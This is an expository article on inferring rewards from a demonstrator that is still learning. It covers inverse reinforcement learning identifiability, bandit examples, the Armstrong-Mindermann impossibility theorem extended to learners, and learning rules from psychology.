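# Identifying rewards when the demonstrator's learning rule is unknown

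## Why might watching someone learn reveal more than watching an expert?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a numerical reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does, by looking for the reward that would explain a record of its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its standard form, which assumes that the agent behaves optimally. The problem arises in many fields. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers, health researchers who want to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit, and engineers who record expert helicopter pilots so that a machine can fly the same way.

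Most of this work assumes that the agent already knows how to get what it wants, but often it doesn't. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that recommends films to a viewer who is still discovering their taste and tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. If the service treated every early choice as a considered preference, it would misjudge the viewer's taste. But the order in which the viewer tried and dropped the other genres also seems to be evidence of that taste, and the service would miss it by watching only after the viewer had settled on thrillers.

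### Rewards, policies and learning rules

A state is the situation an agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. After each action the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that are usually assumed to be known. A reward function gives the value of each action in each state to the agent (in some versions the value also depends on the next state). A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent adds up its rewards over time, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total.

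An observer tries to infer a demonstrator's reward from its recorded behaviour. The observer sees the demonstrator's states and actions but never its rewards, so it must assume something about how the behaviour depends on the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) calls this assumption a behavioural model. The simplest one is that the demonstrator acts optimally. A common alternative is Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × the option's estimated value), where β is a constant. The demonstrator then favours better options but sometimes picks worse ones, and does so only rarely when β is large.

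A demonstrator that is still learning has no single policy, because its choice probabilities change from one round to the next. Its learning rule, which maps its past actions and feedback to its next choice probabilities, stays fixed.

A reward is identifiable if ideal, unlimited data of the given kind would single it out, up to differences the observer has declared harmless. Collecting more of the same data therefore cannot make an unidentifiable reward identifiable. If several rewards remain consistent with the ideal data, they form the identified set, a concept Skalse takes from the economist Charles Manski. Adding assumptions shrinks the set, but any conclusion is then only as reliable as those assumptions.

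An observer who only wants to copy the demonstrator can tolerate a large identified set. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, matching the expert's expected feature totals is enough, even though the match does not determine the weights. The reward itself matters when the observer wants to predict what the demonstrator will do in a new environment or help it do better.

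### Ambiguities that count as harmless

Some differences between rewards leave no trace in behaviour, and observers mostly ignore them. The easiest is an added constant. A diner who values the soup at 2 and the fish at 3 orders the same dish as a diner who values them at 7 and 8. With an endless, discounted stream of choices, adding 5 to every reward adds 5/(1 − γ) to the total of every policy, and their order stays the same. (This does rely on the demonstrator being unable to stop early. If it can leave the game, an extra 5 per round is a reason to stay.)

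Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change an optimal demonstrator's behaviour, so an observer cannot infer the scale of the rewards from it. Values of 4 and 6 lead to the same order as 2 and 3, just as prices in cents lead to the same purchases as prices in dollars. Under Boltzmann choice, the observer can infer the scale if they know β. If they don't, they cannot distinguish strong preferences pursued carelessly from mild preferences pursued with care, because doubling every reward and halving β gives identical behaviour.

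Potential shaping takes a little more work. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, and replace the reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path the added terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, so the value of every policy that starts in the same place shifts by the same amount. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a commuter can take the bus straight home, worth 8, or walk through a park, where the first leg is worth 0 and the second leg, which ends at home, is worth 10. Walking has a discounted total of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it beats the bus. Now give the park a potential of 4 and the office and home a potential of 0. The first leg is now worth 3.6 and the second 6, so walking still totals 3.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 9, and the bus is still worth 8. We therefore can't tell from any record of the commute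 whether the person cares only about getting home, as the first reward implies, or likes reaching the park, as the second does.

If the demonstrator maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, its choice probabilities again take the exponential form, and two rewards that depend on state and action produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by shaping. This holds when the environment, discount factor and size of the bonus are known. Kang credits the result to the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar and to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

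Ambiguity that is harmless in the environment where the observer collected the data can matter in a new one. Suppose a lottery ticket wins half the time. Valuing a win at 10 and a loss at 0 leads to the same choices as valuing both at 5. If the chance of winning rises to nine in ten, the ticket is worth 9 under the first reward but still 5 under the second. Skalse concludes that for Boltzmann demonstrators the leftover ambiguity is unproblematic in the original environment but too large to guarantee safe transfer to a new one.

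### An expert at three slot machines

A bandit is a repeated choice among a few options, called arms. Each arm has its own average reward, and each pull gives a noisy sample around that average. A bandit has only one state, so potential shaping only adds a constant to every reward. The only harmless differences left between reward functions are therefore an added constant and a change of scale.

Suppose a bandit's arms A, B and C have average rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. An expert who knows this pulls A every time, so an observer learns only that A is the best arm, however long the record. The expert would behave the same way if the averages were 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, or if B were the worst arm. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) notes that the identifiability problem is especially severe in bandits for this reason.

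If we ignore constants and scale, the three averages reduce to one unknown, the ratio between the gaps, where an arm's gap is the amount by which its average falls short of the best arm's. Here B's gap is 0.1 and C's is 0.6, a ratio of one to six, but the expert's behaviour fits every ratio. The ratio matters if, for example, the demonstrator has to choose between B and a coin flip between A and C. With averages of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, it should take B, which gives 0.7 on average against 0.5 for the coin flip, but if B's average were 0.3, it should take the coin flip.

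The problem disappears with two arms because, once the observer ignores constants and scale, the only thing left to learn is which arm is better. Skalse proves that in any environment larger than one state and two actions, some rewards share all their optimal actions but rank some policies differently. The proof is a counting argument, since there are finitely many ways to label actions as optimal but infinitely many ways to rank policies.

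An expert who sometimes makes mistakes can be more useful than one who never does. A Boltzmann demonstrator that knows the three averages and has a β of 5 pulls A about 60% of the time, B about 37% and C about 3%. An observer who knows β can calculate the gap between two arms' averages by dividing the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies by β. This advantage fades as the demonstrator gets better. At a β of 50 it would pull C roughly once in ten trillion rounds, and in practice the observer would never see it. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) describes the same problem with learners, because many different gaps produce almost the same behaviour once play has concentrated on one arm.

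The observer learns about B and C from pulls that a perfect expert would never make, but can use those pulls only with a model of why the demonstrator makes them.

### Russell's question

A learner makes many such pulls because it does not yet know which arm is best. The idea of exploiting this dates back to the start of the field. Cao and colleagues credit Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, with observing that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. As a possible way round this, Russell asked, in words that Guo and colleagues quote, whether an observer could find the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

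That might work because of how a careful beginner would play the three machines. Payouts are noisy, so one pull of C can easily pay more than one pull of A. The beginner tries the machines in turn, keeps a running average for each, and drops a machine once its average is too far behind the leader's for chance to explain. The number of pulls needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a small gap takes much longer to detect than a large one. C's gap is six times B's, so the beginner should drop C about 36 times sooner. If it gives up on C after 250 pulls, it will keep trying B for around 9,000.

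The observer sees none of the payouts but can reverse this reasoning. B lasted 36 times as long as C, so C's gap is about six times B's. This ratio could not be inferred from the expert's behaviour. For two standard bandit algorithms, Guo and colleagues used this idea to build estimators whose error shrinks to zero as the record gets longer.

The demonstrator loses reward by making the mistakes that inform the observer. Its regret is the total reward of the best fixed choice minus the total it received. In the example, 250 pulls of C add about 150 to the regret and 9,000 pulls of B add about 900, so the regret over 100,000 rounds is about 1,050, or roughly 0.01 per round. A no-regret learner's regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. It may still make many informative mistakes early on, but the faster it stops making them, the less information the observer gets.

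### What the observer has to know already

The backwards reasoning assumed that the beginner drops an arm when the evidence against it reaches a set strength, which was not in the record. Guo and colleagues give a simple counterexample. A demonstrator that "explores then commits" pulls arms at random for a period fixed in advance, then picks the arm with the best average and stays with it. Over 100,000 rounds, the random period might last about 2,150 rounds. This demonstrator is also a no-regret learner, but it stops pulling B and C at the same moment, after about the same number of pulls of each, whatever their gaps are. An observer who applied the earlier reasoning would conclude that B and C are about equally bad, though one is six times worse than the other.

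Real demonstrators are more complicated than either of these. Petriconi and colleagues describe a friend at a casino who is known to play a competent strategy, but we don't know which one. The friend might abandon a machine early because it pays badly, because the first few pulls were unlucky, or because they already had a poor opinion of it. In each case the friend acts on a belief about the machine that can be wrong. Petriconi and colleagues therefore try to recover these beliefs, and argue that without further information they are the only reward-related quantities that can be inferred from a learner's actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues try to recover the true reward, but accept that any guarantee requires assumptions about how the learner chooses and how it learns from experience.

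Watching a learner gives the observer far more data than watching an expert, but also more to infer. A learner's record reflects a new set of choice probabilities every round, whereas an expert's reflects only one set per state. But a learning rule has to specify what the demonstrator would do after every possible history, and the observer sees only one history. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved that, for fixed behaviour, an observer cannot separate the reward from a freely chosen planner, the map that turns a reward into a policy. A freely chosen learning rule might likewise prevent the observer from identifying the reward when behaviour changes.

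Changes in behaviour over time may narrow the set of rewards that fit, or a suitable learning rule may make any reward fit. Which is true depends on what one assumes: that the rule makes the demonstrator improve, that it keeps regret low, that the observer knows the rule, or that the observer can offer payments and watch how the demonstrator responds.

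## Does the impossibility theorem for planners and rewards cover learners?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved their impossibility theorem for agents that follow a fixed policy. The theorem also applies to learners if we redefine what counts as a state, and a version holds even when the demonstrator discovers its reward only by receiving it. Watching behaviour change rules out one kind of explanation, but it does not rule out any reward.

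### Planners and rewards

People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. They procrastinate, for example, or fear a loss more than they value an equal gain. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice will mistake a repeated error for a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat both the reward and the planner as unknown, where the planner contains all of the agent's rationality and bias.

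In the theorem's setting, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a policy picks one action in each state. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour of a demonstrator that follows policy π if p(R) = π. The observer has ideal data because it knows the environment and all of π.

Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward. The commuter who walks home through the park may love the park or hate it, since a planner that always returns "walk through the park" fits both. Behaviour barely restricts the planner either, because it rules out only planners that don't return π for any reward.

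This ambiguity differs from those already known. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh separated harmless changes to the reward, such as rescaling, from cases where the environment never gives the demonstrator a choice that would distinguish between rewards. An observer can resolve the second kind by watching an optimal demonstrator in enough different environments. More environments don't help against the planner in the proof, because it can contain a fixed response for each new one.

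A Bayesian observer faces the same obstacle. To judge how well a reward R explains the policy π, it must add up the probabilities of all the planners that would turn R into π, so it needs a prior over planners. Every planner-reward pair compatible with π predicts the same behaviour, so more data cannot correct a wrong prior.

The theorem matters most when somebody acts on the inferred reward. Suppose a helper has to choose a policy on the demonstrator's behalf and any reward is possible. For some reward R, let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can collect. If the helper's policy collects V, its regret relative to the best policy is M − V. But the reward might be −R, in which case the best possible total is −m and the helper collects −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least half of that. If we pick the R with the widest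 range between M and m, we find that every policy has some reward for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. In a single choice between two options, the largest possible regret is 2 and the helper can do no better than flip a coin, which limits its regret to 1.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had already proved this bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for an agent whose observed reward may be distorted in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann applied the bound to demonstrators by treating the demonstrator's policy as a distorted version of the optimal one. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) thought this left little novelty in the impossibility theorem itself, and advised them to emphasize their argument about simplicity.

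### Why simplicity was supposed to help

Impossibility results of this sort often lose their force once simple explanations count as more probable than complicated ones. A planner that happens to return the right policy for an arbitrary reward looks contrived, so one would expect a preference for simplicity to remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not, and their argument starts from three degenerate decompositions:

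- The indifferent pair combines a planner that always returns π with a reward of zero everywhere. The demonstrator wants nothing and does what it does anyway.
- The greedy pair combines a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else. The demonstrator wants to do exactly what it does.
- The anti-greedy pair reverses both parts of the greedy pair. The demonstrator hates everything it does and always picks the worst option.

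Any decomposition (p, R) also has a negated pair, (−p, −R), that produces the same policy. The planner −p reverses the sign of the reward before applying p, so −p applied to −R gives p(R). The behaviour of someone who reliably gets what they want therefore also fits someone who wants the opposite and just as reliably acts against that goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Adding a few lines to the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair turns it into a program that outputs the indifferent pair. The added lines apply the planner to the reward, which gives π, and then output the indifferent pair for π. These lines are the same for every demonstrator. If they are at most c bits long, the indifferent pair is at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair.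 The same argument covers the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. For the negated pair, the added lines only need to flip two signs.

These results are proved for programming languages that can express the added lines briefly. This condition is necessary because complexity depends on the language. For example, one could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true planner and reward, and every other pair takes millions of characters.

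The other half of the argument is the conjecture that any decomposition people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons. First, a reasonable pair has to specify how large each bias is in each situation, while the degenerate pairs contain no such detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and people, and even one person's may change, so a reasonable pair seems to need information that is not in the behaviour. Third, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe for it.

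The conjecture is the weaker half of the argument. A reasonable pair is complex, but not necessarily more complex than the alternatives, because the behaviour is complex too. The shortest program that generates the behaviour might work by running a realistic planner on a realistic reward, in which case the indifferent pair would be a few lines longer. The same NeurIPS reviewer objected that the submitted version assumed the reasonable pair was more complex without justifying it, but found the reply convincing and raised the score.

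The result about the negated pair does not depend on the conjecture. It puts the two pairs within c bits of each other in complexity, so one may still be slightly simpler. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a ten-bit difference makes the simpler pair about a thousand times as probable as the other. But a difference of that size may come from the choice of language, and if it makes the wrong pair more probable, no observation of the demonstrator will reverse it.

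### A learner is one policy with a long memory

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a policy picks an action from the current state alone, but a learner's choice also depends on what happened earlier. In a footnote, they handle history-dependent agents by including the whole history in the state. They do not discuss learners, but with this change their theorem extends directly to learners.

Suppose a beginner is playing three slot machines, each of which pays 1 or 0. The usual description has one state, in which the beginner's behavior changes over time. But the state can instead be defined as the full record of pulls and payouts so far. Each round has six possible results, so after ten rounds there are about 60 million possible records. The learning rule assigns a choice to each record, so it is a single fixed policy on the set of records. Everitt and colleagues define agents this way from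 the start, with a policy that "specifies how the agent will learn and react to any possible experience".

Theorem 1 now applies. For any reward function, including one that depends only on which machine the beginner pulls, there is a planner that returns this policy. (Armstrong and Mindermann's policies are deterministic, but the proof also works if the policy gives probabilities.) The theorem still holds when the beginner's behavior changes over time, because in this description the policy itself does not change. Each record is longer than the one before, so no record recurs, and the beginner never does two different things in the same state.

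In the theorem, the observer even knows what the beginner would choose after every one of these records. A real observer sees only a single run, usually without the payouts, so they have strictly less information.

### When reward arrives only as feedback

A reasonable objection to this extension is that a planner can respond to rewards the demonstrator has never experienced, because it gets the entire reward function as input, while a learner can't. In the setting of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for instance, the learner finds out the reward of an action only by taking it, so the reward function can affect behaviour only through the feedback it generates. Such a learner could not implement many of the planners that Theorem 1 allows, and one might hope that the theorem fails when those planners are left out.

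The theorem still holds for learners, and a small example shows why. Suppose machine A pays out 80% of the time and machine B 30% of the time. The demonstrator picks its first machine at random and then follows a learning rule called "win-stay, lose-shift". It stays with the same machine if the last pull paid and switches if it didn't. The chance that it pulls A is 50% in the first round, 75% in the second and about 78% in the long run. The observer sees a demonstrator that quickly comes to favour A.

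Suppose the reward is reversed, so that a payout is worth −1 and no payout is still worth 0. A demonstrator that repeats its last pull after −1 and switches after 0 makes exactly the same pulls as before, although it now favours the machine with the lower average reward. The same construction works for any learning rule. A second rule that flips the sign of all feedback and then applies the first will make the same choices under the negated reward as the first rule makes under the original.

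A different construction makes every reward fit the observed pulls. Suppose the demonstrator ignores its real payouts. After each pull, it draws an imaginary payout, with an 80% chance of a win for A and 30% for B, and applies win-stay, lose-shift to that. An observer who sees only the pulls cannot distinguish this demonstrator from the original, however long the record. The real machines could therefore have any payouts, and B could be the better one.

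The same demonstrator can also be described without imaginary payouts, by a rule that repeats A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3. For a more complicated learning rule, the replacement averages the original rule's choice probabilities over all the feedback that could have accompanied the actions so far under the original reward, weighting each possibility by its probability given those actions. The replacement depends only on past actions and gives every sequence of actions the same probability as before, so it still meets the definition of a learning rule and is compatible with every reward function.

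An observer who also watched the payouts would see the original demonstrator switch after a loss, which a demonstrator with imaginary payouts would do only by chance. This shows that the demonstrator reacts to coins, but not that it wants them. The coins are now one more event in the record, and an indifferent demonstrator could have a fixed habit of staying put whenever they drop.

### What a change of behaviour rules out

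Changes in the demonstrator's behavior have not helped the observer so far, but they can rule out the greedy pair. In that pair, the demonstrator knows its reward function, the reward depends only on the current state and action, and the demonstrator always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It therefore always takes the same action in a given state. This explanation fails if the film viewer picks a comedy one evening and a thriller the next in what counts as the same state.

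A greedy viewer can switch between comedies and thrillers only if the two are equally rewarding. So if a learner has tried every option in a state, the greedy explanation works only if all the options there have the same reward. The anti-greedy pair fails in the same way, since the lowest reward in a state is as fixed as the highest. A far-sighted optimiser with an endless, discounted future can also change its action in a state only if there is a tie, but between long-run totals instead of immediate rewards. With a deadline, it could change its action without a tie, for example by abandoning a long project when too little time is left to finish it.

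The observer can keep the greedy pair only by letting the reward depend on history. The viewer would then want a comedy on Monday, a thriller on Tuesday after a comedy on Monday, and so on for every possible record. In a blog post about the theorem, Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses another button until the outsider presses the switch again. The agent may always want to press the first button, with the switch overriding its will as coercive brain surgery would, or it may always want to press the second, with the switch freeing it from a tiresome social obligation. Both readings use a fixed reward and a planner that sometimes fails. If the agent is instead read as always fully rational, its reward must depend on how many times the outsider has pressed the switch.

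Behaviour could also change because the reward itself drifts. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes studies of animals whose goals may shift with fatigue, satiation and curiosity.

An observer who assumes a fixed reward over the original states can use changes in behaviour to reject the idea that the demonstrator always does what it most wants. That is some progress, because this idea can never be refuted for an agent with fixed behaviour. But it rejects a planner-reward pair without ruling out any reward. The indifferent pair survives because its planner can return a changing policy as well as a constant one. The negated pair survives because flipping the sign twice doesn't affect when behaviour changes. The construction with imaginary payouts shows that every reward over the original states is still compatible with the record.

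### Simplicity when the demonstrator is learning

The proofs about simplicity assume only that the planner turns the reward into the policy, so they also hold for policies defined on records. They also apply to a learner that depends on feedback. A program that contains a learning rule and a reward needs only a few extra lines to flip the sign of both. A few more lines would make the rule generate its own feedback from the old reward, and the program could then set the official reward to zero.

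Preferring simple explanations removes most of the rewards that the theorem allows. If the demonstrator acts on imaginary payouts, its real reward can be anything, but an elaborate real reward makes the description longer without helping to explain the behaviour. The candidates whose descriptions stay close to the minimum length include the original reward, its negative and zero. These are bad candidates for a helper who wants to act on the result, because maximising the negative leads to the worst available policy and zero gives no reason to prefer any policy.

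If rewards may depend on history, the greedy pair stays close to minimum complexity, because a short program can define the reward as 1 for whatever the learning rule would do next. If rewards may depend only on the original states, an observed change in the learner's action rules the pair out. Armstrong and Mindermann consider requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex, but point out that one could get around this by splitting the states into two groups and using the indifferent pair on one and the greedy pair on the other. With rewards that depend only on the original states, this fails wherever the learner has changed its action without a tie. The requirement is still not enough, because negating both the planner and the reward barely changes their relative complexity.

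The conjecture that the reasonable decomposition is far from the simplest looks doubtful for simple learners. A standard bandit algorithm and three average payouts each take only a few lines to write. A table of the policy would need an entry for each of 60 million possible records after only ten rounds, so the shortest way to specify the policy is very probably to run the algorithm on the payouts. The intended pair is then one of the simplest, and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer because they contain it. Armstrong said in a talk that a program that only does unrestricted search is similarly short and that few interpretations fit it, so he would need very little information to find the right one. He took this as a sign that toy examples are too simple to be of much use. The conjecture is about humans, however, and nobody has a short program for how a human learns.

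Observers might penalise slow explanations as well as long ones. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent pair stays near the minimum under two measures of complexity that include running time. This is easy to believe for learners, because generating imaginary feedback and applying the old rule to it takes about as long as applying the old rule to real feedback.

### Absurd planners and normative assumptions

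The obvious objection is that nobody would believe in these planners. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof of Theorem 1 trivial. A commenter on Armstrong's post said that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. He argued that this one choice is enough to discard the reversed reward and the zero reward, and that a modest number of such examples should leave mostly sensible candidates.

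Armstrong replied that the named degenerate pairs are easy to exclude, but that a great many nearly degenerate ones would remain, and that excluding those too would amount to specifying the right answer by hand. He did not show how many constraints it would take, and the theorem does not establish this either. The commenter may be right that a few are enough for some purposes. But the knife example works only because we already know two things that don't follow from the choice alone: people generally don't want to be stabbed, and they are generally able to avoid it when they are holding the knife themselves.

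Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No amount of observed behaviour can confirm these beliefs. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people routinely infer each other's wishes and mostly agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from watching behaviour. They compare the point to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

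*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* illustrates how easily such assumptions go unnoticed. Suppose a company wants to filter clickbait, roughly, material that people click on but would not really want to see. Its programmers label examples, train a classifier, check the results and correct the errors. They use their own sense of what readers want at each step, even though the work looks like ordinary engineering. This works as long as the programmers and the readers have similar assumptions, and is likely to go wrong where they differ.

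Looking inside the demonstrator helps identify its reward only if we can tell what its internal variables mean. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is better. In this situation the two rewards are exact opposites, and her call fits both. A variable in her algorithm called "probability of winning, estimated from cards" would settle the question if someone could establish that it means what its name suggests, which is a hard problem of its own for a human brain.

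A commenter on the clickbait post extended this argument with two chess programs, one that maximises its score and one that minimises the negated score. If the second runs on a machine that stores positive and negative numbers the other way round, the same wires light up in the same pattern as for the first. The commenter concluded that the difference between the two is in our description and not in the machine. Armstrong agrees that a preference is an interpretation of an agent, but thinks the problem remains because anyone who wants to satisfy an agent's preferences has to choose an interpretation. This seems right for an observer who has to act, since a helper that adopts −R by mistake and competently maximises it will minimise R.

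Recent work accepts that assumptions are needed and disagrees mainly about where to get them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the theorem to explain why methods that use only behaviour need strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour. At Armstrong's talk, the researcher Daniel Filan objected that the theorem's notion of preference is too thin, because anything that affects decisions could count as a preference. In ordinary usage, preferring something makes a person more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion is needed.

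For the demonstrator at two machines, Filan's suggestion is to assume that it is more likely to repeat a pull after a higher reward and that it treats both machines alike. The first condition excludes the reversed rule, which repeats a pull after the lower reward, and the rule with imaginary payouts, which ignores real rewards. An observer who sees the demonstrator repeat A 80% of the time and B 30% of the time can then conclude that A pays out more often. Both conditions are normative assumptions, and the second can easily fail even for ordinary learners. If the demonstrator has a habit of returning to A that is unrelated to its payouts, the same percentages could arise when B is the better machine.

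## Which parts of a learning rule can stand in for differences in reward?

Nobody thinks that gamblers or film viewers ignore their payouts or flip the sign of all their feedback, though demonstrators that do so are useful for proving theorems. The learning rules that psychologists and economists fit to real people and animals are more ordinary and have only a few adjustable numbers, but some of these numbers can still stand in for a difference in reward. Changing them usually shifts only the zero point or scale of the inferred rewards, which an observer can often ignore, but it sometimes makes the worse arm look better.

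### Two kinds of learning rule

In value learning, the demonstrator keeps an estimate Q of what each arm pays. After a pull that pays r, it updates the estimate for that arm:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the demonstrator received and what it expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves. If α is 0.2, a payout of 1 raises an estimate of 0.5 to 0.6. Boltzmann choice then turns the estimates into choice probabilities. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019), a guide for psychologists, uses this model as a running example. The model is the one-state version of the Q-learning algorithm.

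The other kind of rule has no estimates. The demonstrator has only its choice probabilities and an aspiration level A, the payoff it treats as satisfactory. If it chose an arm with probability p and received r, then p changes by

λ(r − A)(1 − p) if r is at least A, or λ(r − A)p if r is below A,

where λ sets the speed of learning. The probabilities of the other arms adjust so that the total stays at 1. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller developed rules of this type for psychology in the 1950s, and John Cross brought them into economics in 1973. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001) described them as well established in behavioural psychology but new to game theory.

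### Exchanges that keep the order of the arms

Suppose a value learner has an α of 0.2 and a β of 4, its estimates for both arms start at 0, and its first pull of arm A gives a reward of 1. Its estimate for A rises to 0.2, and β times the estimate is 0.8, so it picks A next with a probability of 69%. If we double the reward and halve β, the estimate rises to 0.4 and the product is still 0.8. The same is true after every later pull, because doubling the rewards doubles every estimate. A change in β can therefore stand in for a change in the scale of the rewards throughout learning, as it can for an expert.

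This matters in research on depression. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, asked whether people who feel less pleasure are less sensitive to rewards or learn from them more slowly. Instead of using β, their model multiplies each reward by a "reward sensitivity", ρ. Across 392 experimental sessions, depression and loss of pleasure were associated more strongly with a lower ρ than with a lower learning rate. But a lower ρ could instead mean that people enjoyed the rewards as much as anyone but chose more randomly, as *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* also points out.

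The learning rate can stand in for the scale of rewards only early in learning. A learner with an α of 0.1 and a β of 4 responds to its first win exactly as one with an α of 0.2 and a β of 2 does, because the product of α and β is 0.4 for both. After five wins in a row on A, with B still at 0, the first learner picks A 84% of the time and the second 79%. If the wins continue, these figures approach 98% and 88%. Huys and colleagues used this long-run difference to separate learning rate from reward scale, but warned that doing so probably takes a lot of data. Other researchers fix one of the two parameters. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) sets β to 25 for everyone because β trades off with the learning rate, and describes this as common practice.

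An aspiration level shifts the zero point of the reward. Suppose λ is 1 and the demonstrator has just chosen an arm that it picks half the time. A payoff of 0.7 with an aspiration level of 0.5 raises the arm's probability to 0.6, and so does a payoff of 0.2 with an aspiration level of 0. The observer can learn whether a payoff was satisfactory, and by how much relative to other payoffs, but can't tell whether the payoffs and aspiration level are both low or both high.

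The aspiration level may also move, as in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (Börgers and Sarin, 2000), where it drifts towards the payoffs the learner receives. This can help a learner whose initial aspiration level is so high that even the best arm would otherwise fall short of it. It can also produce probability matching, in which the learner keeps choosing each arm in proportion to how often it pays. Adding 0.5 to every payoff and to the initial aspiration level still leaves every difference r − A unchanged, so the learner's behaviour stays the same.

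Starting estimates play a similar role in value learning. Adding the same amount to all rewards and all starting estimates leaves choice probabilities unchanged, since they depend only on the differences between estimates. But many researchers assume that estimates start at 0, which fixes the zero point of the reward scale. Suppose two arms are equally good, α is 0.2 and β is 5. If both arms pay 1 and the estimates start at 0, one pull of A raises the chance of pulling it again to 73%, so the demonstrator seems attached to whatever it tried first. If both arms pay 0 and the estimates start at 1, one pull of A lowers that chance to 27%, so the demonstrator seems to like variety.

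### Starting values and aspirations that differ between arms

A learner may start out expecting more from one arm than from another. If its estimate for B starts at 0.9, B pays 0.5 and α is 0.2, the estimate falls to 0.63 after five pulls. It would fall by the same 0.27 if it started at 0.5 and B paid 0.1. A drop in B's popularity therefore shows only that B paid less than the learner expected. If A's estimate has settled at 0.4, the learner will still prefer B in the end, because its estimate for B approaches 0.5. An observer who ranked the arms by which one was gaining popularity would wrongly put A above B.

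An arm's starting value loses influence only when the learner pulls that arm. At an α of 0.2, about a tenth of that influence remains after ten pulls. Suppose A gives a reward of 0.5 and its estimate starts there, while B gives 0.9 but its estimate starts at 0. With a β of 20, the learner tries B about once in 22,000 rounds, so a record of a thousand rounds would almost certainly look the same if B gave no reward.

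Researchers handle starting values in different ways. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), which models how travellers learn from experience, estimates a starting value for each option within limits set by the experiment. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* uses 0.5 for options that can win and −0.5 for options that can lose, which fitted the choices better than using 0 for every option. Its main result about learning rates held under every scheme tested, including one that estimated the starting values.

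Aspiration levels can make the apparent ranking of rewards the exact reverse of the true one, however much data is collected. The standard rule has one level for all arms, but people often hold different options to different standards. Suppose a diner values meals at 0.4 at a canteen and 0.7 at a famous restaurant, with aspiration levels of 0.2 for the canteen and 0.8 for the restaurant. The canteen is 0.2 above its level and the restaurant is 0.1 below, so the diner comes to choose the canteen more often. A second diner has a single aspiration level of 0.5 and values the canteen at 0.7 and the restaurant at 0.4, which gives the same differences. The two diners disagree about which meal is better, but they have the same choice probabilities after every possible sequence of meals.

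Even a single aspiration level can mislead an observer who has only one record. Suppose A always pays 0.7, B always pays 0.4, the aspiration level is 0 and λ is 1. Both payoffs are satisfactory, so pulling either arm makes the learner more likely to pull it again. A learner that starts with even odds has about a 22% chance of pulling B in every round.

### Habit and novelty

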